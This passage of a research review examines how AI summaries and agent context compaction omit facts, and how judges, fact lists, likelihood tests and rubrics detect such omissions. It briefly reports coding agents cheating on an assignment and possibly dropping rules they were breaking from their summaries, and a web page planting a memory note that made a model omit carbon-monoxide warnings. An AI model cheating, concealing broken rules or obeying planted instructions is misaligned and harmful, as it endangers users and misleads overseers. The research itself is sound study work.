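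Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's code and results remaining in files, which it can reread after compaction, while the rules exist only in the conversation. Because the files give the agent separate access to most of the source, the data processing inequality doesn't limit its knowledge of its own work to what the summary preserves. But the agent won't necessarily use everything it can access. When Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file and told the agent where to find it, scores did not improve.

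The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Compaction lost 6.2% of requests for features, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Overall, it kept 81% of users' constraints, far more than the 17% Wang and colleagues report. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because feature requests were the largest group in the real sessions and a summarizer needs them to describe the task. Wang and colleagues instead inserted rules into mostly unrelated histories.

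These results don't show that lost rules caused cheating on the software assignment, because in these runs cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead have caused the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

### When the reader already knows the missing fact

An omission can seem serious and still change few decisions. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested AI assistants on 100 everyday questions about health, money, law and safety. Each question had two or three critical items that a good reply should include. The assistants answered questions rather than summarizing documents, but they still selected what to leave out for brevity. In some tests, the assistant's memory contained a note that the user preferred short answers.

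In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized a web page containing a planted instruction and saved a note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. When the user, who had an attached garage, later asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, the model replied only, "Under an eave or awning." It didn't mention the danger of carbon monoxide or the need to keep the generator away from doors and windows. When the note recorded only a preference for short, simple answers, the model still advised keeping the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

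In the reader test, GPT-6 Luna played the user. It received the user's situation, the question and the reply, and then stated a plan. Another model judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed. The table shows results averaged over the five assistants.

| What the assistant remembered | Replies missing a critical item | Harmful or uninformed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the facts of the user's situation | 8% | 20% |
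| Also that the user is anxious and prefers short, simple answers | 28% | 23% |
| Also a preference for short answers without warnings, planted by a web page | 44% | 20% |

Omissions became several times as common, but the share of harmful plans rose by at most three percentage points. The rise from 20% to 23% was the only statistically significant one (p = 0.04) among six comparisons with ordinary replies, so it could be due to chance. Cahyono attributes the small effect to the reader, a capable model that filled the gaps from its own knowledge. Its confidence was also lower after the very short replies, and in 86–99% of cases its answers included something to check before acting.

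The test may not be sensitive enough to detect much harm. Only 8% of ordinary replies missed a critical item, yet 20% of the plans made with them were judged harmful or uninformed. Most of those plans must have had another cause, such as a reader that ignored good advice or a judge that was too strict.

The missing items were also general knowledge. Any capable model has learned that a generator produces carbon monoxide, and this reader had been told about the garage. General knowledge would not reveal whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin. The result is good evidence that readers can compensate for omitted warnings they have already learned, but it is little evidence about facts found only in the source, which are the main concern when a summary replaces a medical record or a company filing.

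### Human readers

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the original. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, an account of the experiment from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, attributes the difference to the summaries' more positive framing.

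In the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels the source and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the framing has changed if the labels differ. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, speed and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The summary mentions the apps and customization options but omits the speed and appearance, which changes the label from neutral to negative even though every statement in the summary is true.

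That example would discourage a buyer, and in the first version, summaries of product reviews weakened praise more often than they strengthened it. The direction of the effect on buyers therefore probably depends on the reviews and the models. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra purchases were mistakes, because a summary could have removed either an irrelevant complaint or a serious one. The researchers acknowledge in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* that the stakes were low. They expect the effect could be larger for medical documents or school admissions, but the experiment didn't test either.

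The change in total purchases is only a minimum for the flip rate, which is the share of people whose decisions changed. If a summary persuades some people to buy and discourages an equal number, the total stays the same although many decisions have changed.

A model is the right test subject when a model will read the summary, as in compaction. Models can also help test summaries meant for people. If a model can work out the right decision from a summary, and couldn't have known it otherwise, the summary must contain enough information for that decision. People may still fail to use that information. In Hsu and Tan's test with restaurant reviews, a model trained for the task predicted later ratings far better than people did from the same summaries. A model's success is therefore weak evidence that human readers will manage.

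A model's failures don't reliably carry over to people either. A doctor may know the patient, notice that allergies are missing from the summary and ask. Cahyono's model reader nearly always answered that it would check before acting, but giving that answer took no extra effort, and a doctor at the end of a shift might not take the time to check. People also differ in how far they trust an AI summary and how carefully they read it. Prompting a model to act as a non-expert doesn't reproduce those differences.

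An experiment with doctors would face the same difficulty that Liu and Liu found with long filings. A doctor with five minutes to read a forty-page record may overlook the allergy, and would then make the same mistake with the full record as with the summary. The experimenter would have to compare both decisions with the best one the record supports, as well as with each other, to detect this.

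## Detecting facts that a summary omits

A changed decision shows that a summary lost something, but not which fact it lost, so developers also check summaries directly. They often use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares a summary with its source and reports problems. These judges are much better at finding unsupported claims than omissions.

### Checks that start from the summary

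Most checks go through the summary one sentence at a time. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, for example, define

faithfulness = summary sentences without a factual error / all summary sentences

The score divides the number of correct claims in the summary by the total number of claims in the summary. A summary that correctly states the three routine facts from the patient record example but omits the allergy therefore scores 3/3. A checker can find the missing allergy only by starting from the source.

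A model can miss omissions even when it is shown the source. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and an ordinary file-comparison program could have done the task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on F1, which penalizes both missed lines and wrongly reported ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Performance was an average of 56.9% lower on deletions than on insertions.

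Fu and colleagues' explanation is that each token in the input has a "key" that attention can match, but a deleted line has none. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A checker of real summaries can't do this, because it would need to know where the gaps are. The models they tested all date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may score much higher.

Models show the same weakness when they review answer keys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and found that models noticed a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. A reviewer can check a listed answer directly, but has to think of a missing answer before noticing its absence.

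### How common omissions are

Audits of AI scribes usually report omissions as a share of all errors. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two products on scripted consultations. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five products on 14 simulated consultations and found that omissions made up 76.3% of errors.

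In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share was only 23.1%, partly because the strict review rejected suspected omissions especially often. It upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the note restated the fact elsewhere.

Doctors also can't use the share of errors that are omissions to judge how often to expect one, because that share rises when a product makes fewer errors of other kinds. Audits agree more closely when they count the notes that contain omissions. Fox and colleagues found verified omissions in 15.4% of notes, and they cite a pilot in which physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes. Rates per sentence are much lower. In another study they cite, 50 doctors found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and hallucinations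 in 1.47% of note sentences.

Commission errors can outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* covers a scribe that processes video as well as sound. The scribe made 46 errors across 2,160 items about patients and their medicines, of which 36 were commission errors and 10 were omissions. In one commission error, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. The allergy is lost, as it would be in an omission, but the record contains a false sentence that a checker can find.

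### Scoring a list of facts

To start from the source, a checker can turn it into a list:

1. Extract the facts from the source as short statements, each with a single piece of information.
2. Compare each fact with the summary. Set *m* to 1 if the summary conveys the fact and to 0 if it doesn't.
3. Give each fact a weight *w* and calculate the weighted recall.

weighted recall = Σ (*w* × *m*) / Σ *w*

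Both sums are over all the facts on the list. For the patient record, two choices of weights give these results:

| Omitted fact | Recall with equal weights | Recall with allergy weighted 1 and routine facts 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.3/1.3 = 0.23 |
| One routine fact | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.2/1.3 = 0.92 |

Equal weights produce the same tie as counting unanswered questions. The second set of weights breaks the tie because somebody decided that the allergy matters ten times as much.

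Even unweighted, the list has an advantage over the decision flip rate, which detects a missing allergy only in the 2% of patients who have one. The other patients' records contain the entry "no drug allergy". If the list includes such negative findings, a program that never mentions allergies loses points on every record.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method for conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 lists the facts in the conversation and up to ten possible diagnoses, then marks the facts that the summary omits. A partly missing fact counts as omitted, so a summary that reports only "pain" omits "severe pain". Each omission scores 1 if the fact is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. In a summary about a patient with fatigue, an omitted low hemoglobin level scores 1 and an omitted trip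 to Vermont scores 0.1, though the trip could matter a great deal if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

A second score allows for overlap between facts. GPT-4 groups facts that support or contradict a diagnosis in the same way, and each fact in a group of *n* scores 1/*n*. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only clue to a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1, however unlikely the infection is. If pain and swelling both suggest inflammation, they score 1/2 each. This roughly accounts for what the reader can learn from other facts, but omitting the pain still scores 1/2 even if the summary mentions the swelling and that is enough to reveal the inflammation. MED-OMIT takes the highest score for each omitted fact and adds these up. The total is therefore a weighted count of omissions rather than a recall, and a longer conversation has more facts that a summary can be penalized for omitting.

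Three doctors reviewed GPT-4's judgments on 330 facts. They agreed with 80.0% of its judgments about whether the summary omitted the fact, and with 89.3% of those about the fact's importance. They saw some of its answers before giving their own, which may have increased the agreement.

Song and colleagues use a simpler score in FineSurE. They define completeness as the share of listed "key facts" that the summary conveys. In effect, a key fact has a weight of 1 and any other fact a weight of 0. On news summaries, completeness correlated with human scores at 0.688 when people had chosen the key facts and at 0.571 when GPT-4 had. The human scores relied on the same human-chosen facts, so the first correlation mainly measures how well the method matches key facts to the summary. The second also depends on how well a model can decide which facts are important.

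A list can also have omissions. In one test by Chen and colleagues, models decided whether single words met a stated rule and also listed all the words that did. As model size rose from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing all the matching words. Giving GPT-5.1 time to reason almost eliminated the gap. Reasoning helped because the task had a simple rule, but no simple rule picks out the important facts in a consultation.

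### Judges tested on notes with known gaps

To measure how well judges detect omissions, Fox and colleagues built the test notes for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools commercially, and one of the methods they recommend is their own design. They have published the test data and the prompts. They built the notes in four steps:

1. A model extracted a sheet of facts from the transcript of a consultation without seeing any note, and three further model calls audited the sheet.
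2. Models used the sheet to repair an existing note, since the original notes contained errors of their own.
3. They made a flawed copy of the repaired note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.
4. Models from different companies verified the edit.

This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. Most of the tests used 495 of the pairs.

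Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the clean one, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. Fox and colleagues tested eight judges that differed in what they had to check, how they answered, and whether they answered once or combined eight answers. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of the judges.

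| What the judge checked and how it answered | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score out of 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| The same, combining eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

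The first judge was not instructed to look for omissions, so its failure is unsurprising. The others were, and they did only slightly better. The last two columns matter more in practice because a hospital has one note to check and no clean copy to compare it with. None of these judges flagged flawed notes much more often than clean ones.

Rewording the instructions did little to improve detection. The prompt for one judge that Composo uses in its own evaluations included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line changed the judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling it to report omissions raised the figure to 0.556. Asking a judge eight times instead of once added at most about 0.05. A program that repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept the most successful versions produced no reliable improvement on new notes.

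These judges had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let a completeness judge reason first, its discrimination on a smaller set of omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. Results also varied by model. With a Gemini model, one design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and under 4% of clean ones. In both tests, the judges were still better at detecting added or altered content.

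Human reviewers may not have this bias. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors. The task and the texts were different, so the comparison is only indicative.

### Listing the facts before judging the note

Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first is a pipeline that uses separate calls to extract the facts, grade how serious each omission would be, and check each fact against the note. It flags a note if any critical fact is absent. The second uses a single prompt, produced by the rewriting program, that has the judge list the facts and check them one by one. This method flags any note that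 scores below 10 out of 10, and it worked only when the judge was allowed to reason.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods miss most flawed notes. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it directly, while the single prompt gives only a score.

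The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its discrimination on the smaller set rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A version of the pipeline that judged each fact separately reached 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts into a recall score loses much of the information. Each consultation has about 38 facts, so one omission lowers the score very little. Clean notes averaged 0.953, and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the recall score caught 7.6% of flawed notes in the smaller set, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Recall is better suited to comparing summarizers over many notes than to deciding whether one note is safe.

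The pipeline might have an unfair advantage, because it lists facts much as the test's builders did. But a simpler fact-list method with different prompts scored 0.801 on discrimination, slightly above the pipeline's 0.786. A more serious limitation is that no independent clinicians have confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes.

Real notes are also harder to judge than the test notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their scribe audit. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the audit had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit's strict reviewers had rejected. With a new threshold chosen for real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm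 rate of 5.2%.

A fact list can't replace a check for unsupported claims, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the summary. On added or altered content, the pipeline's average score had a discrimination of 0.661, lower than any of the eight ordinary judges' scores. The single prompt, applied to the note as a whole, scored 0.978.

### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source, keeping the summary fixed, and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes, instead of asking a model whether the fact is missing. This resembles the scrambling used to measure semantic information, but it measures the effect on the summary's probability instead of on a system's survival.

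For a source X and a summary S of T tokens, a language model first calculates the average log-likelihood:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(*s*ₜ | X, earlier tokens of S)

The sum is over the tokens *s*ₜ of the summary. The model doesn't write anything. It reads the existing summary and reports how probable each token was, given the source and the tokens before it. The calculation is then repeated with X′, a copy of the source in which a plausible alternative replaces the fact. The difference is

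Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

If the summary states the fact, it should fit the altered source less well, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero. Karkehabadi and colleagues average Δ over up to three alternatives and use −Δ as the omission score.

In one example, a speaker says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary keeps "nearly three quarters", and the other replaces it with "a large share". Changing the fraction in the source to two thirds, one half or one third reduced the first summary's likelihood by an average of 0.081 per token more than the second's.

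Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 such pairs, based on meeting transcripts and their summaries. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640, although several of the text-comparison methods were the researchers' own adaptations of published ones.

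Other tests confirmed that the score responds to the target fact. With one alternative per fact, the AUROC was 0.713–0.779. It fell to 0.533–0.553 when the researchers shuffled the alternatives among the examples, and to about 0.5 when they deleted an unrelated passage. Deleting the target fact worked about as well as replacing it.

But the score also depends on wording. A summary that copies a phrase from the source becomes less likely when that phrase is reworded in the source, even if the meaning stays the same. To correct for this, Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of rewording the fact. The AUROC for a single alternative then fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, although the second calculation excluded four pairs that had no usable rewording. Much of the original signal therefore seems to come from shared wording. This may also be why the method did best on quantities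 (0.888 with one of the models) and worse on the reasons for decisions (0.719), which a summary is more likely to rephrase.

The test is small, and an automated check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs. Excluding them hardly changed the results.

### A fact that survives only in passing

A note can omit a penicillin allergy from its allergy section but mention it in the treatment plan, where the doctor chose doxycycline "because of her penicillin allergy". Fox and colleagues built 57 test notes of this kind by removing the main statement of a fact and leaving a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline's rule flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

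Whether this is a failure depends on the reader. The note still conveys the allergy, so an ideal reader loses nothing and a judge that passes the note is right. But a doctor who looks only at the allergy section will miss it. In 55 of the 61 such cases in the full collection, the restatement was under a different heading from the missing statement. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section of the note separately, which would count the allergy as missing from the allergy section.

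Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test restatements, but their formula implies that the method would correctly treat the allergy as conveyed if the source mentions it only once. Changing that mention would make the phrase in the treatment plan less likely, so Δ would rise. The signal would be weak in a long note, because Δ is an average over all the tokens and only a few of them concern the allergy.

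The result is less reliable if the source mentions the allergy twice, once in a list of allergies and once in the discussion of treatment. If only the list is changed, the second mention still supports the summary's phrase. Δ could then stay close to zero, and the method would wrongly report an omission. Karkehabadi and colleagues count such unchanged duplicates among the defects in their test pairs. Changing every mention would solve the problem, but it requires finding them all first.

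### Recall as distortion, likelihood as evidence

In compression terms, distortion is the weighted share of listed facts that the summary omits, or one minus the weighted recall. Someone must first choose the facts, their weights, and how finely to divide them. If every fact has equal weight, splitting "takes 75 mg of aspirin daily" into a drug, a dose and a frequency triples its influence on the score.

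COVERAGE-TRACE measures how much evidence a summary gives about one fact. Multiplying Δ by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of p(S | X) / p(S | X′), the ratio of the summary's probabilities under the two versions of the source. By Bayes' rule, a reader who already knows the rest of the source should multiply the odds of X against X′ by this ratio after reading the summary. For example, if a summary is ten times as likely when the patient has an allergy as when the patient has none, odds of 1:49 for an allergy (a probability of 2%) should rise to 10:49 (17%).

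The mutual information estimate that He and colleagues used compares probabilities in a similar way, but here a patient's name can't raise the score because it is the same in both versions of the source.

The ratio can also account for omissions that convey information. If a program always reports allergies, a summary without an allergy entry implies that the patient has none, but a check against a fact list would mark "no drug allergy" as missing. To measure this correctly, the scoring model's predictions would have to reflect what the program usually reports. Karkehabadi and colleagues use general-purpose models, so their score reflects what those models would predict a summary to mention.

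Their method also leaves the user to choose the fact and its alternatives. Replacing "allergic to penicillin" with "allergic to latex" tests whether the summary shows which allergy the patient has, while replacing it with "no allergies" tests whether the summary shows that the patient has an allergy at all. The score doesn't reflect how serious the omission would be.

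## Deciding which omissions matter

Every omission score gives each omission a weight, even if the weights are all equal. The weights represent how bad each omission would be for the reader. Developers could calculate the weights if they knew this, but few do, so they rely on a written rubric, the choices clinicians made in past summaries, a set of labelled examples, or a language model's ratings of importance.

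The hardest facts to weight are those that rarely matter but are decisive for one patient. In a test by Fox and colleagues, a physician read the transcript of a consultation and graded a two-day cough as having no plausible clinical consequence. The patient also had findings in the calf that, together with the cough, suggested a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. The physician later moved the cough to the most serious grade.

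### Written rubrics

Fox and colleagues wanted to grade each fact in their test notes as critical, supporting or peripheral. They first had two language models grade 171 items without a rubric. The models agreed on 66% of them, but two graders who both use "critical" often will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected if each grader assigned the same mix of grades at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two models had a kappa of 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. Their disagreements were mostly in the same direction. Of 52 items that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

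Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with examples for each grade. A missing drug allergy is one of the examples of a critical error. The grader imagines that the note contains the error and works through four steps:

1. If a competent doctor might plausibly act differently because of the error, grade it critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, grade it critical.
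3. If it materially weakens the note as a clinical record, grade it supporting.
4. Otherwise, grade it peripheral.

A grader who is unsure which of two grades to give chooses the lower one. The first step resembles decision loss because it concerns a change of action, but it doesn't measure how harmful the change is.

With the rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 items. The whole increase can't be attributed to the rubric, because the graders and the items had also changed. The first pair of graders were successive generations of one model family, while the second pair came from different families. When Fox and colleagues returned to the original, harder design, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still well above 0.177. The rubric also made the grades more severe. On the same 472 items, one family's share of critical grades rose from 51% to 64%.

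Two models can agree and both be wrong, so clinicians checked some of the grades. A physician on the research team graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching 14 and differing by one grade on the other six. Of the seven facts the models had graded as critical, the physician graded only three as critical. In the scribe audit, an independent clinician matched 9 of 12 grades and the physician matched 16 of 20. Every mismatch was again by one grade, but the independent clinician's grades were lower than the rubric's and the physician's were higher. These samples are too small to show whether the rubric is too strict or too lenient.

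A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement on other tasks. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three commercial models used the same rubrics to score the same answers to medical cases. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians' scores 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed 28–30%.

The cough shows a rubric's strength and its dependence on the grader. The grader considers each fact in the context of one consultation, so an ordinary symptom can still be critical, and the model that applied the rubric did grade the cough critical. The physician, who graded 24 facts in under eight minutes, changed the cough's grade only after seeing the model's grade and reasoning. Ten of the 24 were facts that the model had graded critical and found missing from the note. The physician graded one of these critical at first, and six after reading the model's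 reasons. The test can't show whether the model's grades reflected context that a hurried reader missed or its explanations were just persuasive.

The grade can also depend on what was found. The physician graded a normal pulse examination as supporting but said that absent pulses would be critical. A doctor reading a note that leaves out the examination can't tell whether the pulses were normal or absent.

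### Learning from past summaries

Lin and colleagues trained their omission detector, OmitEHR, on decisions clinicians had already made about what to include in a summary. For 5,000 hospital admissions, they paired the notes, 2.9 million sentences in total, with the account of the stay that a clinician had written for the discharge summary. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence of the notes by whether the clinician's account stated its content directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A small model then learned to predict from the notes alone which sentences a clinician would use.

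To check a new AI summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and keeps the top 100. A language model then searches the summary for the content of each sentence, and OmitEHR flags any the model doesn't find. A check takes 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the language model. It costs about six times as much if a language model also judges the importance of every sentence.

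On 750 admissions not used in training, OmitEHR achieved an AUROC of 0.828 at identifying the sentences the clinician had used, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5-mini, prompted to judge importance directly, scored 0.806. But GPT-5-mini had also supplied the labels, and it agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled 300 of the sentences (kappas of 0.41 and 0.45, against 0.65 between the clinicians). When Lin and colleagues used the clinicians' labels for those sentences instead, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR 0.820, a difference that was not statistically significant.

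A blinded review gives stronger evidence for OmitEHR. Two clinicians examined its ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, those averages were 3.32 and 0.68. The clinicians usually rejected a candidate because it didn't matter, so judging importance was a bigger problem than checking whether the summary covered it. The review didn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission.

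Past summaries also contain omissions, including the clinician-written reference notes that researchers often use as the standard for judging AI notes. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes, from two public collections of consultations, with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that could affect the patient's understanding or care. The notes averaged 10.7 such differences in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and more than half of the differences were missing facts. Some notes also removed doubt. One turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

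The 100% figure partly reflects a strict audit by a single model, and the notes in the first collection are brief by design. Those notes also cover consultations rather than hospital stays, so the audit doesn't measure errors in OmitEHR's training data. Still, it shows that a clinician's omission of a fact is weak evidence that the fact was unimportant. If clinicians forget facts at random, a model trained on thousands of admissions can average out the mistakes, but it is harder to correct for facts they habitually leave out. For example, if a hospital lists allergies in a separate part of the discharge summary, its clinicians have little reason to repeat them in the account of the stay, and the model would learn that allergies don't belong in a summary.

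OmitEHR would probably miss the cough. Summaries leave out most coughs, so a sentence about one should get a low score unless the model connects it with the calf. The full version of OmitEHR can make such connections because it reads each sentence together with others from the admission. But a version that scored each sentence separately did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.825, so the model seems to learn little from combinations of facts. A sentence outside the top 100 never reaches the check. Even when Lin and colleagues trained a version to find only content that clinicians had stated directly, about a fifth of those sentences fell outside the top 100.

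### Guarantees from labelled examples

Rubrics and trained models both produce scores, and someone still has to decide how low a score is low enough to leave a sentence out. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting such a threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, apply it to summaries made of sentences copied from the source. The user chooses β, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and α, the share of summaries that may fall short. The calibration then works as follows:

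1. Collect *n* documents and label the important sentences in each.
2. Have a model score the importance of every sentence.
3. For each document, find the highest threshold that still keeps a share β of its important sentences. If β is 1, this is the lowest score of any important sentence.
4. Arrange these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position α × (*n* + 1), rounded down.
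5. In a new document, keep every sentence that scores at or above this threshold.

The resulting guarantee is

P(summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

For example, with 100 labelled documents and α = 0.1, the method uses the tenth-lowest threshold. The summary of a new document falls short only if that document needed a lower threshold. If the new document is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101. The chance that it is among the lowest ten is 10/101, or 9.9%.

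The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are bad, but bad scores lead to long summaries. Kuwahara and colleagues set a target of keeping 80% of the important sentences in 80% of summaries. With scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method could remove only 37% of the sentences in earnings calls, although people had marked just 10% as important. Rewriting the selected sentences as fluent prose voids the guarantee, because a language model may drop some of their content.

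"Important" here means labeled as important, so if the labels never mark allergies, a program can omit every allergy and still meet its guarantee. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and a hospital administrator could label the same records differently and get different thresholds. They had human sentence labels for only two of their collections. For the others, they matched sentences to existing summaries or had GPT-4o mini supply the labels.

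Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, show how much the labels can matter. Their system flags source sentences that seem both important and missing from a model-written summary. They calibrated it to leave, on average, at most 15% of a document's important omissions unflagged. GPT-5 supplied the labels, guided by a human-written reference summary. On consultation notes, the system left 3.3% of omissions unflagged by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's, which is above the 15% target. Only about 15 documents had clinician labels, so these figures are rough. The reference summaries came from one of the two collections that Fox and colleagues audited, so GPT-5's labels may also have missed some of the facts those summaries left out.

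The flags can still be useful. Three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions in a set of summaries without the flags, while the clinicians and the flags together found 79.0% in the same amount of time. But on long documents, the system had to flag 62–72% of the source's sentences to meet its target.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee is only an average over documents. In the patient record example, if α is 0.1, the program may fail for one patient in ten, so it could omit the allergy for all of the 2% who have one. Setting α to 0.01 would protect at least half of these patients on average, but it requires at least 99 labelled records. About one in seven sets of 99 records would include no patient with an allergy, and a threshold calibrated on such a set could omit every allergy. The guarantee would still hold because it also averages over possible calibration sets.

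The method gives even less protection to a cough that matters in one case in a thousand. It also counts all important sentences equally, so a summary that must keep 80% of them can omit the one about the cough. Both groups of researchers leave weighting by importance or severity to future work.

### A model's own sense of importance

Without any of these aids, a summarizer relies on what it learned in training about which content is important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models treat as important by shortening their summaries and observing what disappears. Thirteen models summarized medical abstracts, meetings and sections of research papers in 10 to 200 words. For each kind of text, the researchers listed 10 to 21 questions that a summary might answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. A question counted as more important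 to a model if the model's summaries still answered it at short lengths. Eighteen experts rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5.

Repeated runs of the same model ranked the questions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but the models' correlation with the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24. For example, three physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5. Asking the models to rate the questions directly raised the correlation with the experts to 0.32. These direct ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with what the models kept in their summaries, so they are a poor way to predict what a model will leave out.

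The experts didn't always agree with each other either. The correlation between them was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical abstracts, but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers. Their disagreement can't fully explain the models' weak correlation with them, because it was also weak for meetings and medical abstracts, where the experts agreed more. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be closer to the experts.

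The models evidently didn't drop a topic just because it was uncommon, which is encouraging for rare facts. Only 26% of the medical abstracts reported side effects, but the summaries of those abstracts consistently included some of that information. But the experts rated types of question for a whole collection, not facts in a single document, so the experiment can't show whether a model would recognize that a cough had become important for one patient.

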